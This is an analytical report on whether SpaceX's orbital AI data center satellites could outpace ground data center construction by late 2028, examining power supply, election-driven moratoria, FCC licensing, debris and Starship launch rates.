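Data center builders bypass the grid by generating electricity on site. SpaceX started in Memphis with gas turbines on trucks and is now installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries there. It has twelve 380-megawatt turbines on order from Doosan of South Korea, about 4.5 gigawatts in all, according to NextBigFuture's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center*. SpaceX also casts some turbine blades itself. SemiAnalysis counts at least 12 manufacturers that each have orders for more than 400 megawatts of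 gas power at US data centers, and expects over 40 gigawatts of data centers to have their own power by 2028.

These shortages slow construction on Earth. Musk's forecast depends on construction still being slow at the end of 2028, but the new gas plants and turbines should be arriving around then. Local opposition could still stop sites that have all the equipment they need.

### What orbit would have to beat in late 2028

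The projections below run from mid-2026 to the end of 2028 and hold the cost of a gigawatt constant. In the first case, the rest of the world keeps building at its 2026 pace, and SpaceX has 8 gigawatts at the end of 2028, a Morgan Stanley figure that NextBigFuture reports. In the slow case, cloud companies' spending grows 19% a year, the rate implied by Wall Street estimates of $850 billion for 2027, and SpaceX builds as much as it could buy with the spending analysts forecast. In the fast case, cloud spending keeps growing at this year's rate of 64%, and SpaceX meets its 2027 target and then also grows 64% a year.

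| Added per month in late 2028 | No growth | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX on the ground (GW) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Everyone else (GW) | 1.2–2.0 | 1.8–3.1 | 4.1–6.8 |
| World total (GW) | 1.4–2.2 | 2.3–3.6 | 5.5–8.2 |
| AI1 satellites to match SpaceX's ground sites | 1,100 | 2,900 | 8,000 |
| AI1 satellites to match the world | 8,000–13,000 | 13,000–20,000 | 31,000–47,000 |

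The fast case is hard to believe. It would require the cloud companies to invest $1.9 trillion in 2028, and according to Epoch AI their capital spending already takes up most of their operating profits. BNEF's upper bound, which assumes forecast chip sales are the only limit, is 325 gigawatts of data center capacity added worldwide between 2023 and 2033. The fast case would add that much in two to three years, and even the slow case is above BNEF's average for the decade. But official forecasts of AI's growth have tended to be too low, and demand for computing is still rising quickly. The most likely rate seems to be between 2 and 3.5 gigawatts a month, so the 3 gigawatts in the earlier invented example was about right.

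SpaceX is raising the rate its satellites have to beat by also building on the ground. If it adds 10 gigawatts there in 2027 and continues at that pace, or about 0.83 gigawatts a month, it will need about 4,800 AI1 satellites a month just to match what it adds on the ground. That pace would add between 40% and 70% to the rest of the world's 2026 rate.

Musk argues for orbit because he expects electricity and permits on Earth to run short, but this argument is also weaker if his plans on Earth succeed. Ten days before he made the forecast, he told investors that SpaceX would have far more power and cooling in 2027 than it needed to switch on its chips. If SpaceX can do that in a year with turbines and batteries, its rivals can presumably add part of that capacity by the end of 2028.

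SpaceX's satellites and ground sites may need the same computers. Musk said in August that SpaceX expected to use the computer designed for Starmind on the ground as well, because it would be simpler and cheaper than a normal rack. SpaceX will then have to choose whether to put each rack it buys in a building, which it can finish in five months, or in a satellite, which still needs a rocket. The company has not explained how it would decide. Its S-1 presents both businesses to investors, but *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* reports that the filing contains no schedule for moving work from one to the other and no estimate of how much business orbit would take from the ground. If SpaceX sent most new racks to orbit, it would have to give up ground capacity of the kind customers already pay for.

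## Local opposition, the November 2026 elections and Musk's remark

A town council can block a data center even if the developer has the chips, turbines and money to build it. On November 3, 2026, a few days after Musk made his forecast, Americans voted for a new Congress and for governors in 36 states. Voters in ten states also decided local measures about data centers. Musk's case for computing in orbit depends partly on politics slowing construction on Earth, and these results are the best recent evidence on whether it will.

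### Musk's posts on election night

A little after 1 a.m. on November 4, Musk ended a day of silence on X by posting "Data centers in space looking pretty appealing right now" (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Musk Says "Data Centers In Space Looking Pretty Appealing Right Now"*). He added, "Guess my election-interfering space lasers didn't work this time". Webindia123's *Election-interfering space lasers didn't work* (2026), a wire report from the Indian agency ANI, calls both posts sarcastic. The second was probably aimed at people who had accused him of using his satellites to tamper with earlier votes.

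Musk spent about $446 million on the elections, according to the best-sourced total, which comes from Whalen (2026), *Post election, Texas is no longer Musk’s 'AI oasis'*, a summary of a Politico article. Whalen calls it the most that anyone other than a candidate has ever spent, and adds that nearly all of Musk's preferred candidates lost. Tiarsmith cites $474 million from The Next Web and half a billion from 404 Media. NBC's figure of about $250 million covers only congressional campaigns, so it is compatible with the others.

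One of Musk's biggest investments was in the Texas Senate race, where the Democrat James Talarico beat the Republican Ken Paxton. In his victory speech, Talarico compared his campaign to David's fight with Goliath and named Musk among the giants.

The posts contain no new information about satellites or dates. Musk had been arguing since the summer that permits and electricity would run short on Earth, and he made his forecast before anyone had voted. But he was at least partly serious. *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference* (Rogers, 2026) reports that within days he told the New York conference by video link that "the pitchfork level for data centers is pretty high".

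### What voters decided

Reports of the local results seem to conflict. Tiarsmith writes that voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 measures. *The Midterms’ ‘AI Earthquake’ & the Voter Veto* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that collects the main news coverage, cites an Axios report that about two dozen measures passed and a Washington Post report that at least 29 places had new bans or restrictions. The figures of 40 and two dozen are both based on data from Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections.

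A total of 41 data center measures were on the ballot. The morning after the vote, Axios counted only the measures to restrict or block development that appeared to have passed in early returns. The figure of 40, published a day later, covers every measure on which voters sided against data centers. It could therefore include late results and votes in which opponents defeated a proposal, such as a zoning change a developer wanted. The Post counted places instead of measures. The figure of 40 is a better guide to these voters' mood, while the range from two dozen to 29 better indicates how many new restrictions exist.

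Neither is representative of the country. The United States has more than 3,000 counties and many more towns, and data center questions mostly reach the ballot where opponents have already organized.

The races for governor matter more because a state can pause construction everywhere within its borders. Three of the four winners below had backed some form of moratorium, a legal pause on approving or building new data centers.

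| State | Winner | Position on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Gina Hinojosa, who beat Greg Abbott | Immediate moratorium until the legislature sets rules on water, electricity and local consent; an end to tax incentives |
| Ohio | Amy Acton, who beat Vivek Ramaswamy | Conditional moratorium, with an exception for projects that meet a list of requirements |
| Georgia | Keisha Lance Bottoms | Moratorium on new construction |
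| Pennsylvania | Josh Shapiro, re-elected | Against speculative projects and those that residents oppose |

All four are Democrats, but the backlash is bipartisan. Abbott, a Republican, had declared a moratorium on new data center permits in September. Parekh notes that both nominees in Texas and both in Ohio supported a pause, so a pause was likely whoever won. This agreement makes the opposition look durable, since developers can't wait for the other party to return to power. It also means the election changed less than it appeared from the headlines.

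Data centers did not decide the national result either. In the television networks' poll of voters, 56% called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their choice, but the issue ranked last of the five listed, far below government corruption, the war in Iran and the cost of living. The question also measured only how much the issue mattered to voters, not whether they supported or opposed data centers.

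### How investors reacted

SpaceX's shares were down 7.4% on the day, at $125.86, late in the morning of November 5, despite the idea that voters were pushing computing into space. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing from data centers on the ground, were down about 10% and 14%. Amazon and Microsoft, which build more data centers than either company, rose.

These prices are weak evidence about the election because they were taken midway through the second trading day after the vote, and Tiarsmith warns that one of the three falls has no clear link to the vote. Still, investors who expected computing to move to orbit quickly should have wanted to own SpaceX. The fall in its share price makes more sense if they were thinking about its present AI business, which is entirely on the ground and has to grow several times over to meet its 2027 target.

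### From the vote to orbit

For the election to help Musk's forecast come true, the new restrictions have to stop construction that would otherwise have finished by late 2028, and the blocked projects must not be built in another state or country instead. The companies behind them then have to choose satellites, and SpaceX has to be able to supply them in time. Permission problems must not hold up the satellites too.

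Texas is the strongest evidence that restrictions will have a real effect. Developers plan to build about a quarter of the industry's new US data centers there, according to estimates cited by the Post. News reports differ on SemiAnalysis's estimate of the state's share of capacity due in 2028, giving it as either nearly 30% or 41%. Sam Koppelman of Hunterbrook Media, an investigative outlet connected to a hedge fund, told Politico that Texas was supposed to be "an AI oasis" where companies could build whatever happened elsewhere. The hedge fund connection gives Hunterbrook some commercial interest in the views it expresses, but Koppelman's description of what the industry expected is fair.

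Hinojosa takes office in January 2027 and wants her moratorium to last until the legislature writes new rules, in a session that ends mid-year. That pause would last five or six months. Axios reports that a pause of more than six months would cause extended delays to sites due in 2028, so hers would be close to that limit. But a project already waiting for a permit when Abbott stopped issuing them in September would be delayed by about nine months.

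Much of the construction could continue despite a moratorium, because most US data centers due in 2027 are already being built. GLJ Research, an investment research firm, estimates that about 13 gigawatts of capacity in Texas is directly exposed. It expects that projects that have power and permits and are already under construction would continue. Those with power but no state environmental permit would be 12 to 18 months late, and those with neither would probably move to Louisiana or Oklahoma or be canceled.

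A delay of that length does not always make Musk's forecast easier to meet. A site due at the end of 2027 that slips by a year opens at the end of 2028, in the month Musk named, and raises the number that satellites have to beat. One due in mid-2028 slips into the second half of 2029, when he expects orbital computing to be far ahead. Only projects that are abandoned or slip past the whole period make his forecast easier to meet.

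The national estimates also cover capacity that could be delayed, and analysts do not expect all of it to be. Axios reports that nearly two-thirds of the capacity due in 2028 could face delays. Bloomberg reports that about half of proposed additions could meet stricter local scrutiny, and Goldman Sachs that the states likely to tighten their rules hold 45% of planned capacity. Axios adds that most political analysts do not expect Democrats to block construction permanently. The investment firm PIMCO expects longer waits for permits and more concessions from developers, even in states without a moratorium. A developer that has to pay for its own power lines, or give a town a share of the profits, can still build its data center, but at a higher cost.

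### How much a pause could lower the target

The previous section's estimates suggest that the world will probably be adding between 2 and 3.5 gigawatts of AI computing a month on the ground in late 2028. The table shows that range reduced for four levels of political trouble. It assumes that the United States accounts for 60% of the world's additions, that the 13 exposed gigawatts in Texas were all due during 2028, and that each satellite averages 175 kilowatts. The Texas figure is converted from site power to nameplate compute using Musk's ratio of 640 megawatts of compute per gigawatt of site power.

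| Political outcome | Added on the ground per month (GW) | AI1 satellites needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 2.0–3.5 | 11,400–20,000 |
| Texas loses all 13 exposed gigawatts | 1.3–2.8 | 7,500–16,000 |
| Two-thirds of US additions miss the date | 1.2–2.1 | 6,900–12,000 |
| All US construction stops | 0.8–1.4 | 4,600–8,000 |

Even in the last row, SpaceX would have to put at least 4,600 satellites into service in a single month. The company took about seven years to launch its first 10,000 Starlink satellites, which are smaller. Politics could plausibly cut the target by about a third. That would matter if SpaceX were close to reaching it, but the company has not yet launched its first AI1.

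The table also overstates the case for orbit, because it counts every blocked project as lost. Computing is easier to move than most industries, since a model running in another state can answer a question almost as quickly. Companies are also looking for sites that need no new construction. The Information, which published Vaughan's newsletter *The Blue Wave May Not Stop Musk’s Texas Data Center Ambitions*, reported that Nvidia wants to avoid the backlash by converting old telephone buildings. Even if only some of these alternatives work, a company whose Texas site is 18 months late can weigh them against a satellite that has not yet flown.

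A national moratorium would close off the domestic alternatives, but it is very unlikely before Musk's deadline. Congress would have to pass it, and either President Trump would have to sign it or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. Trump's term ends in January 2029, just after that deadline. So far he has urged data centers to pay communities a dividend in return for their support, InvestmentNews reported, which would make the centers easier to build.

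If construction slowed sharply, SpaceX would suffer before it gained. Its working sites are in Tennessee and Mississippi, where Musk moved early, but it also has ambitious plans for Texas, where OpenAI and others are further along. SpaceX therefore has more unbuilt capacity at risk in Texas than rivals whose projects are already under construction. It needs revenue from ground computing to pay for satellites and rockets, and it will have no orbital capacity to sell for at least the next two years.

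The shortage of new data centers would help SpaceX by letting existing ones charge more, which would give customers a stronger reason to pay extra for computing in orbit. Amanda Peterson Corio, the Google executive who made the cost objection, also regards permitting as the real bottleneck. Musk could therefore be right about the problem on Earth even if satellites don't solve it by 2028.

### Permission to use orbit

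*FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) presents data centers in space as a way to avoid regulatory limits on the ground. SpaceX doesn't need approval from zoning boards or local voters to put data centers in orbit, but it does need a license from the FCC to communicate with its satellites and another from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch them.

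SpaceX filed its application for the million satellites on January 30, 2026. The FCC (2026) accepted the application in a notice that quotes SpaceX's description of the network as a first step toward a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses all the power of its star. The public had until March 6 to comment. SpaceX replied to the objectors in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), arguing that it needed the satellites to meet surging demand for AI.

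Musk has a good argument about the speed of getting permission. The FCC issued its 14-page approval a little under ten months after SpaceX applied (TechSpot, *FCC gives SpaceX the go-ahead to build a million-satellite data center network*, 2026). That single federal decision covered up to 175 gigawatts of computing, more than 13 times the capacity that GLJ considers exposed in Texas.

Part of the reason is that the FCC considered a narrow question. Its main job is to stop radio users from interfering with one another, and Starmind will use radio only as a backup to its lasers. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX cannot claim protection from other operators' signals in its two radio bands, and it must stop transmitting until it fixes any harmful interference its own signals cause.

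The license also comes with deadlines.

| Deadline | Satellites in service | Average needed per month since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 4,200 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 11,100 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 20,800 |

These deadlines are lenient. The FCC has traditionally given operators six years to launch half of a network and nine to finish it, but SpaceX has twelve and fourteen. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) notes that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX must launch the full million. Normally, an operator that misses a deadline loses the right to launch its remaining satellites and can forfeit a bond of up to about $5 million, a trivial sum for SpaceX.

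To match ground construction at the end of 2028, SpaceX would need roughly the launch rate that the FCC's schedule requires only between 2035 and 2040. The license allows Musk's pace but isn't evidence that the FCC expects it. At 11,400 to 20,000 satellites a month, SpaceX would launch all one million authorized satellites in about four to seven years and then need a new authorization to keep expanding.

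### Debris, astronomy and the remaining objections

CircleID lists Amazon's satellite business, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society among those who opposed the application, whose complaints included interference, collisions and pollution. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Secure World Foundation, which works on the long-term use of space, asked for a technical review that would include the effects of so many launches and of so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere.

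The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The astronomical society said it was "disheartened and dismayed", and argued that the FCC ought to consider effects on telescopes because no other licensing agency can. The ruling leaves some harms from SpaceX's satellites with no agency to review them. A data center in Ohio, by comparison, may have to satisfy a town, a utility and a state environmental agency, each of which can examine a different kind of harm.

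The FCC does regulate what happens to dead satellites, but it has not settled every debris question for SpaceX's license. The license covers six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometers. Four of them, all above 600 kilometers, still need an approved debris plan, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). The FCC also postponed a decision on SpaceX's request to dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere.

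At 500 kilometers, there is enough air to drag a dead satellite down within years, but at 1,000 kilometers the air is so much thinner that it could remain for centuries. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer at Bond University, told Newsweek that even a very small failure rate could leave thousands of dead objects in orbit. If 1% of a million satellites failed and SpaceX could not steer them down, there would be 10,000 dead satellites, almost as many as the 11,000 or so SpaceX satellites now in orbit. They would be concentrated in orbits along the line between day and night, where other companies want to put their own data centers.

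The missing debris plan should not delay the first AI1. Boucher (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, reports that the first satellites would fly just below Canadian ones already in orbit, and according to GeekRadar, the extra requirement does not apply to two lower bands. The plan will matter more as SpaceX fills those bands, and under Musk's forecast, SpaceX would be filling them within months.

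Opponents can ask the FCC to reconsider and can then go to court, but neither step automatically suspends a license. The closest precedent favors SpaceX. In July 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision to license 7,500 Starlink satellites without an environmental assessment, which a group that campaigns for dark skies had challenged. The FCC has since become more welcoming. In July 2026 it voted 3–0 for an order meant to simplify satellite licensing, over objections from the House science committee, according to *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Akin.

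Other countries have less power to intervene. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States is responsible for what SpaceX does in orbit and must show "due regard" for the interests of other states. Radisic argues that decisions that affect the whole world should not depend on one country's licensing and may need new international rules. But the treaty created no body that can refuse a license, and governments are unlikely to agree to create one by 2028.

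Launches are the part of the plan most exposed to the kind of opposition that data centers face. Voters who live near launch sites hear the rockets and lose access to beaches and roads. The FAA's environmental reviews limit the number of launches from each site, and in May 2025 the agency raised Starship's limit in Texas from 5 a year to 25. CSE's *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication* (2026) was one of the late filings against Starmind. The environmental group is now also fighting an FAA proposal to waive environmental rules at launch sites, and it has argued that a SpaceX site in Louisiana deserves its own backlash. Louisiana is one of the states to which GLJ expects displaced data centers to move.

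## How many rocket launches the forecast requires

SpaceX would need to launch Starship about 360 to 625 times a month to add AI computing in orbit as fast as the world is likely to be adding it on the ground at the end of 2028. It launched Starship four times between May and November 2026. The monthly estimate comes from how much computing each ton of satellite provides, how many tons each rocket carries, and how many gigawatts of computing are likely to be added on the ground.

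### Launches per gigawatt

SpaceX says AI1 provides 70 kilowatts of computing per metric ton. In its prospectus, the company expects Starship V3, the version now flying, to carry about 100 metric tons to orbit, according to *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship* (Gene, 2026). Each launch could therefore carry 7,000 kilowatts, or 7 megawatts, of computing. A gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, would take about 143 launches.

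The count of 143 launches assumes that every satellite always runs at its peak of 150 kilowatts. At 70 kilowatts per ton, each satellite weighs 2.14 tons, so a 100-ton launch carries about 47. They average only 120 kilowatts each, or 5.6 megawatts together, so a gigawatt takes 179 launches. Average power is the fairer basis for comparing with computing on the ground, so 179 is the better figure. But if SpaceX based its 70 kilowatts per ton on average power, the satellites are lighter and 143 is correct.

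The larger AI1 that Musk described later in the year requires slightly more launches. At the same specific power, a satellite with a 250-kilowatt peak weighs about 3.6 tons, and 28 fit within the weight limit. They average 175 kilowatts each, or 4.9 megawatts per launch, so a gigawatt takes 204 launches. The number is higher because this design averages only 70% of its peak power, compared with 80% for the June version.

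The next table applies the June figures to the rates of ground construction estimated earlier.

| What satellites would have to match | GW per month | Launches per month (peak power) | Launches per month (average power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's ground sites, slow growth | 0.5 | 71 | 89 |
| SpaceX's ground sites at 10 GW a year | 0.83 | 119 | 149 |
| The world, if all US construction stopped | 0.8–1.4 | 114–200 | 143–250 |
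| The world, most likely range | 2.0–3.5 | 286–500 | 357–625 |

The last row works out to 12 to 21 launches a day. Even launching 10 gigawatts a year, the pace SpaceX hopes to reach on the ground in 2027, would take four or five launches a day.

Enough satellites to supply an average of one gigawatt would weigh about 17,900 tons. Fortune (2026) reported in May that SpaceX says it has launched about 7,400 tons to orbit since 2023, more than 80% of the world's total each year. The satellites would therefore weigh more than twice what SpaceX launched in over three years.

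### A bigger rocket or a lighter satellite

According to the prospectus, later versions of Starship could carry 200 tons, perhaps starting with V4, which Musk has said would fly in 2027. The specific power could also change, since no AI1 has flown. The table below shows how much payload and specific power affect the number of launches required.

| Payload (tons) | Specific power (kW per ton) | Launches per GW (peak) | Launches per GW (average) | Launches per month to match the world (average) |
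|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 286 | 357 | 714–1,250 |
| 100 | 70 | 143 | 179 | 357–625 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 125 | 250–438 |
| 200 | 35 | 143 | 179 | 357–625 |
| 200 | 70 | 71 | 89 | 179–313 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 63 | 125–219 |

Some rows assume 35 kilowatts per ton, and outside estimates have been even lower. Forethought wrote in May, before SpaceX unveiled AI1, that 145 Starship launches would carry about half a gigawatt. That is 3.4 megawatts per launch, or about 23 kilowatts per ton at the 150-ton payload it assumes for a reusable Starship. SpaceX knows its own design better than outsiders do, but satellites often gain weight between the first announcement and launch.

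Starship will probably also carry less than 100 tons to the orbit that AI1 needs. A rocket that flies east from Texas or Florida gains about 400 meters per second from the Earth's rotation. A rocket bound for a sun-synchronous orbit flies slightly west of due north or south, so it has to cancel some of that eastward motion instead. By a rough calculation, it needs about 500 meters per second more, which could reduce the payload by a quarter or more. At 75 tons per launch, a gigawatt would take 238 launches.

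A rocket could run out of room before it reaches its weight limit, depending on how small the satellites fold, and SpaceX gives only AI1's unfolded dimensions. SpaceX has advertised about 1,000 cubic meters of payload space for Starship, or about 21 cubic meters for each of 47 satellites. If the June version's 600 square meters of solar panel folded into layers two centimeters thick, they would take up 12 cubic meters, and the computer would take up about one more. That would leave about 8 for the radiators, structure and engines. With layers three centimeters thick, the panels alone would need 18. So a 100-ton Starship would probably reach its weight limit before it ran out of room, but only narrowly, and all the launch counts here are minimums.

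Cargo space looks like a tighter limit on V4 than weight. Musk wrote on November 15 that the V4 ship would be about 70 meters long, up from 52 for V3, and would hold over 60% more propellant. If the V3 ship holds about 1,600 tons of propellant, the added propellant would fill roughly 17 of the 18 extra meters. V4 could then lift twice as much but would have hardly any more room for cargo, and each satellite in a 200-ton load would have to fold into less than 11 cubic meters. Unless SpaceX enlarges the cargo bay or packs the satellites much more tightly, V4 will not halve the number of launches.

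### What Starship has done

Starship consists of a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage, the ship, which goes on to orbit. In 2026, Starship has flown about once every two months.

| Flight | Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | May 22 | First flight of Starship V3; the ship made a soft landing in the ocean |
| 13 | July 24 | Suborbital; first release of working Starlink V3 satellites |
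| 14 | September 28 | First flight to orbit; 26 Starlink V3 satellites released; both stages came down in the sea |
| 15 | November 13–14 | 26 more satellites released; the tower caught the ship, and the booster came down offshore |

The date of Flight 12 comes from *SpaceX will launch Starship, the world's largest rocket, on critical Flight 13* (Wall, 2026), and the account of Flight 13 comes from *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact* (Boyle, 2026).

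Flight 14 was the first to put a useful payload into orbit. According to SpaceX's own account, reproduced by David (2026) in *SpaceX Report*, one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the ship's six shut down on the way up. The ship burned its other five engines for longer to compensate, and SpaceX brought it down early as a precaution, after nearly two orbits. It is reassuring that the rocket could lose an engine on each stage and still deliver every satellite. But an operator that wants to fly again the same day needs engines that don't fail at all.

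On Flight 15 the ship stayed up for 22.5 hours and then returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it between two mechanical arms on SpaceX's first attempt to catch a ship. SpaceX had planned to catch the booster too, but low fuel cut short the burn meant to return it to the tower, and its guidance system sent it offshore, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026). SpaceX has caught three boosters, all of the first version, and flown two of them again. It has not yet caught a V3 booster or flown a ship twice, though Gene reports that the caught ship could fly again within weeks.

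Outside estimates suggest that a Starlink V3 satellite weighs around two tons. If so, the 26 satellites on each of the two orbital flights weighed about 52 tons, well short of 100. If each flight had carried 26 AI1s of the June design instead, it would have added 3.1 megawatts of average computing power, and a gigawatt would have taken 320 such flights.

### Towers, turnaround and licenses

SpaceX wants Starship to operate much more like an airline. In June its finance chief, Johnsen, said the company was preparing for thousands of launches a year, 张 reports. It was building two launch towers in South Texas, had almost finished one at Cape Canaveral in Florida, and planned to start another there within a year. Musk is aiming for 10,000 launches a year by 2030, according to *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026).

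Musk's launch target is hard to reconcile with his computing forecast. For AI computing in orbit to match the world's in December 2028, Starship would need to launch at a rate of 4,300 to 7,500 flights a year. That is about half to three quarters of the 2030 target, reached a year or more early. If each Starship carries 100 tons, the target is also too low for SpaceX's goal of launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which would take 14,300 to 17,900 launches. At 200 tons, the goal would take 7,100 to 8,900 launches, which is within the target.

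With four towers, SpaceX would have to launch from each one three to five times a day. Forethought reports that SpaceX wants each Starship to fly three times a day, and that its quickest turnaround of a Falcon booster is nine days. A Starship booster returns to the pad within minutes, so it could conceivably fly three times a day. But the ship has to wait in orbit until Earth's rotation brings the tower back under its orbit, about twice a day, so one flight a day is an ambitious target. At that rate, SpaceX would need 12 to 21 ships in constant use. If each ship took six days to prepare, SpaceX would need 70 to 125.

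The same geometry limits when SpaceX can launch. A rocket can enter a particular orbital plane directly only when the Earth's rotation carries the pad through that plane. For the almost permanently sunlit orbit along the line between day and night, that happens near dawn and dusk. If each window lasted two hours, a rocket would have to leave every 12 to 20 minutes to fit in the 12 to 21 daily launches. If each tower managed one launch per window, SpaceX would need six to ten towers for AI satellites alone. It could spread launches over the day by accepting orbits where satellites spend more time in shadow, but those satellites would need bigger, heavier batteries.

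Forethought estimates that each launch would use about 4,500 tons of propellant, so 12 to 21 launches a day would use roughly 53,000 to 93,000 tons. At 20 tons per truck, that would be at least 2,600 truckloads a day. SpaceX would have to pipe in the methane and make liquid oxygen beside the pads.

Existing federal approvals allow far fewer launches than the forecast requires. By Forethought's count, the FAA allows 145 Starship launches a year, with 25 in Texas and 120 in Florida. At the pace needed in late 2028, SpaceX would use up a year's allowance in one to two weeks. Forethought thinks the limit probably will not stop orbital computing, because two executive orders in 2025 directed agencies to shorten or drop environmental reviews of launches. It also warns that increasing launches about a hundredfold could provoke new opposition.

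### How quickly the flight rate would have to grow

SpaceX's other rocket, Falcon 9, holds the best record of any large launcher. It first flew in 2010 and took 15 years to reach 165 launches a year. In the last five of those years, its launch rate doubled about every 22 months, from about 25 launches in 2020 to 165 in 2025. Forethought uses these figures for rockets built, but they match the number of launches, most of which reused an old booster. Falcon 9's fastest recent growth came in 2022, when launches roughly doubled from 31 to 61.

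Falcon can't replace Starship for launching the AI satellites. A reusable Falcon 9 lifts about 17 tons, so all 165 launches of 2025 could have carried 2,800 tons of satellites, or about 0.2 gigawatts at peak power.

The four Starship flights from May to November were 58 days apart on average, or about half a launch a month. Reaching 357 to 625 launches a month by December 2028 would mean multiplying that rate by about 700 to 1,200 in 25 months, or doubling it roughly every eleven weeks. The table shows the results of slower and faster growth, using average power and 70 kilowatts per ton.

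| Flight rate doubles every | Launches in December 2028 | GW that month, 100-ton payload | GW that month, 200-ton payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 months (Falcon, 2020–2025) | 1 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 12 months (Falcon's best recent year) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 6 months | 9 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 4 months | 40 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 months | 170 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 2.5 months | 530 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

If Musk meant just that computing in orbit would overtake SpaceX's own ground sites, the launch rate would need to double only about every three months to reach the 149 launches a month required for 10 gigawatts a year. That is nearly as many launches each month as Falcon made in all of its record year.

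### Other work for the same rocket

AI satellites will have to share Starship with Starlink, which already earns money. Wall reports that SpaceX wants 100,000 V3 satellites, compared with about 11,000 Starlinks in orbit today. Launching them would take about 3,850 flights at 26 satellites each, or 2,000 if a full load is 50. If the satellites last five years, replacing them would take 400 to 770 launches a year, several times the total the FAA now allows.

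NASA is also waiting for Starship. It plans to test the ship in low orbit in 2027, on the Artemis III mission, and wants it to land astronauts on the Moon as early as 2028, according to Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*. A ship reaches low orbit with its tanks nearly empty, so others have to refuel it there before it can go on to the Moon. Filling a 1,600-ton tank takes 16 flights at 100 tons each, and more if propellant boils away between flights. An uncrewed practice landing would need its own refueling, so the two landings could use more than 30 flights. That is a small number for a rocket that flies hundreds of times a month, but at the 2026 pace it would take five years.

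SpaceX has not yet shown that it can transfer propellant between two ships. According to The Space Review, V3 has docking ports for this, and some early flights would carry propellant for tests. Those tests will use launches that could otherwise carry satellites in 2027, when SpaceX has to get better at flying often.

SpaceX wrote in its S-1 that "we may prioritize our own launch payloads" over additional government contracts and outside customers to reach its orbital computing goals, according to Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing*. That wording would help SpaceX with commercial customers. Putting NASA second would be risky, because NASA is already paying for the lunar lander and belongs to the same government that licenses every Starship launch.

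### Launches for replacement

If the satellites last about five years, SpaceX will have to replace a fifth of its network each year, or 200,000 satellites once all one million are in orbit. At 47 satellites per launch, that takes about 4,300 launches a year, or 12 a day. With 28 of the larger satellites per launch, it takes about 7,100 a year, or 20 a day.

SpaceX would first need to replace large numbers of satellites around 2034. If it added 2 to 3.5 gigawatts a month throughout 2029, it would need the same number of launches five years later just to replace that year's satellites, and more to grow. SpaceX will lose some capacity sooner, because nobody can repair a failed satellite. Forethought expects about 9% of the computing in orbit to fail each year. For a 50-gigawatt network, replacing what fails in the first year would take another 800 launches.

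### Could it happen by the end of 2028?

The best argument for Musk's schedule is that Falcon's history is a poor guide to a fully reusable rocket. Each Falcon launch discards an upper stage, so SpaceX had to build 165 of them to fly 165 times in 2025. With a fully reusable Starship, it would need only enough vehicles to sustain the launch rate. Twenty ships each flying once a day would make about 600 launches a month, and a company that can build 20 ships might go from a few launches to hundreds within months. Doubling times calculated from test flights would then be almost useless for predicting later launch rates.

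Forethought's fast scenario describes such a jump. SpaceX masters rapid reuse in 2027, adds two rocket factories by the end of that year and has at least 48 Starships by early 2028. Starships launch more than 10,000 times in 2028, or over 830 times a month. Even at Forethought's low estimate of computing per launch, these launches would carry nearly 3 gigawatts of computing a month, enough to make Musk's forecast true on most assumptions about computing on Earth.

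SpaceX has the money to try. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on buildings and equipment in the last quarter of 2026, up from $19.6 billion in the third. Much of that money, however, will go to data centers on the ground. SpaceX has also just caught a ship on the first attempt, which removes one of the largest doubts about reuse.

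SpaceX has caught its first ship back from orbit and can now inspect it, including the heat shield, which Musk has called the "biggest remaining problem". But SpaceX still has to fly that ship again, then shorten the time between flights, then do the same with many ships. Each step will expose faults that take time to fix. In June, Johnsen expected rapid reuse of the upper stage only "in the next few years". V4 would require repeating part of this work, because a longer ship with three more engines needs its own test flights. In Forethought's slow scenario, rapid reuse begins in mid-2030, and 18 Starships make 1,095 launches in 2031, carrying a total of 4 gigawatts that year.

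Reliability becomes a much harder problem at this scale. Falcon succeeds more than 99% of the time. If Starship launched 357 to 625 times a month and failed on 1% of flights, it would have four to six failures each month. Any of them could destroy a tower or drop debris under busy air routes, and the FAA normally requires an investigation before the next flight. Airlines can fly constantly because their failure rate is thousands of times lower, which took them decades to achieve.

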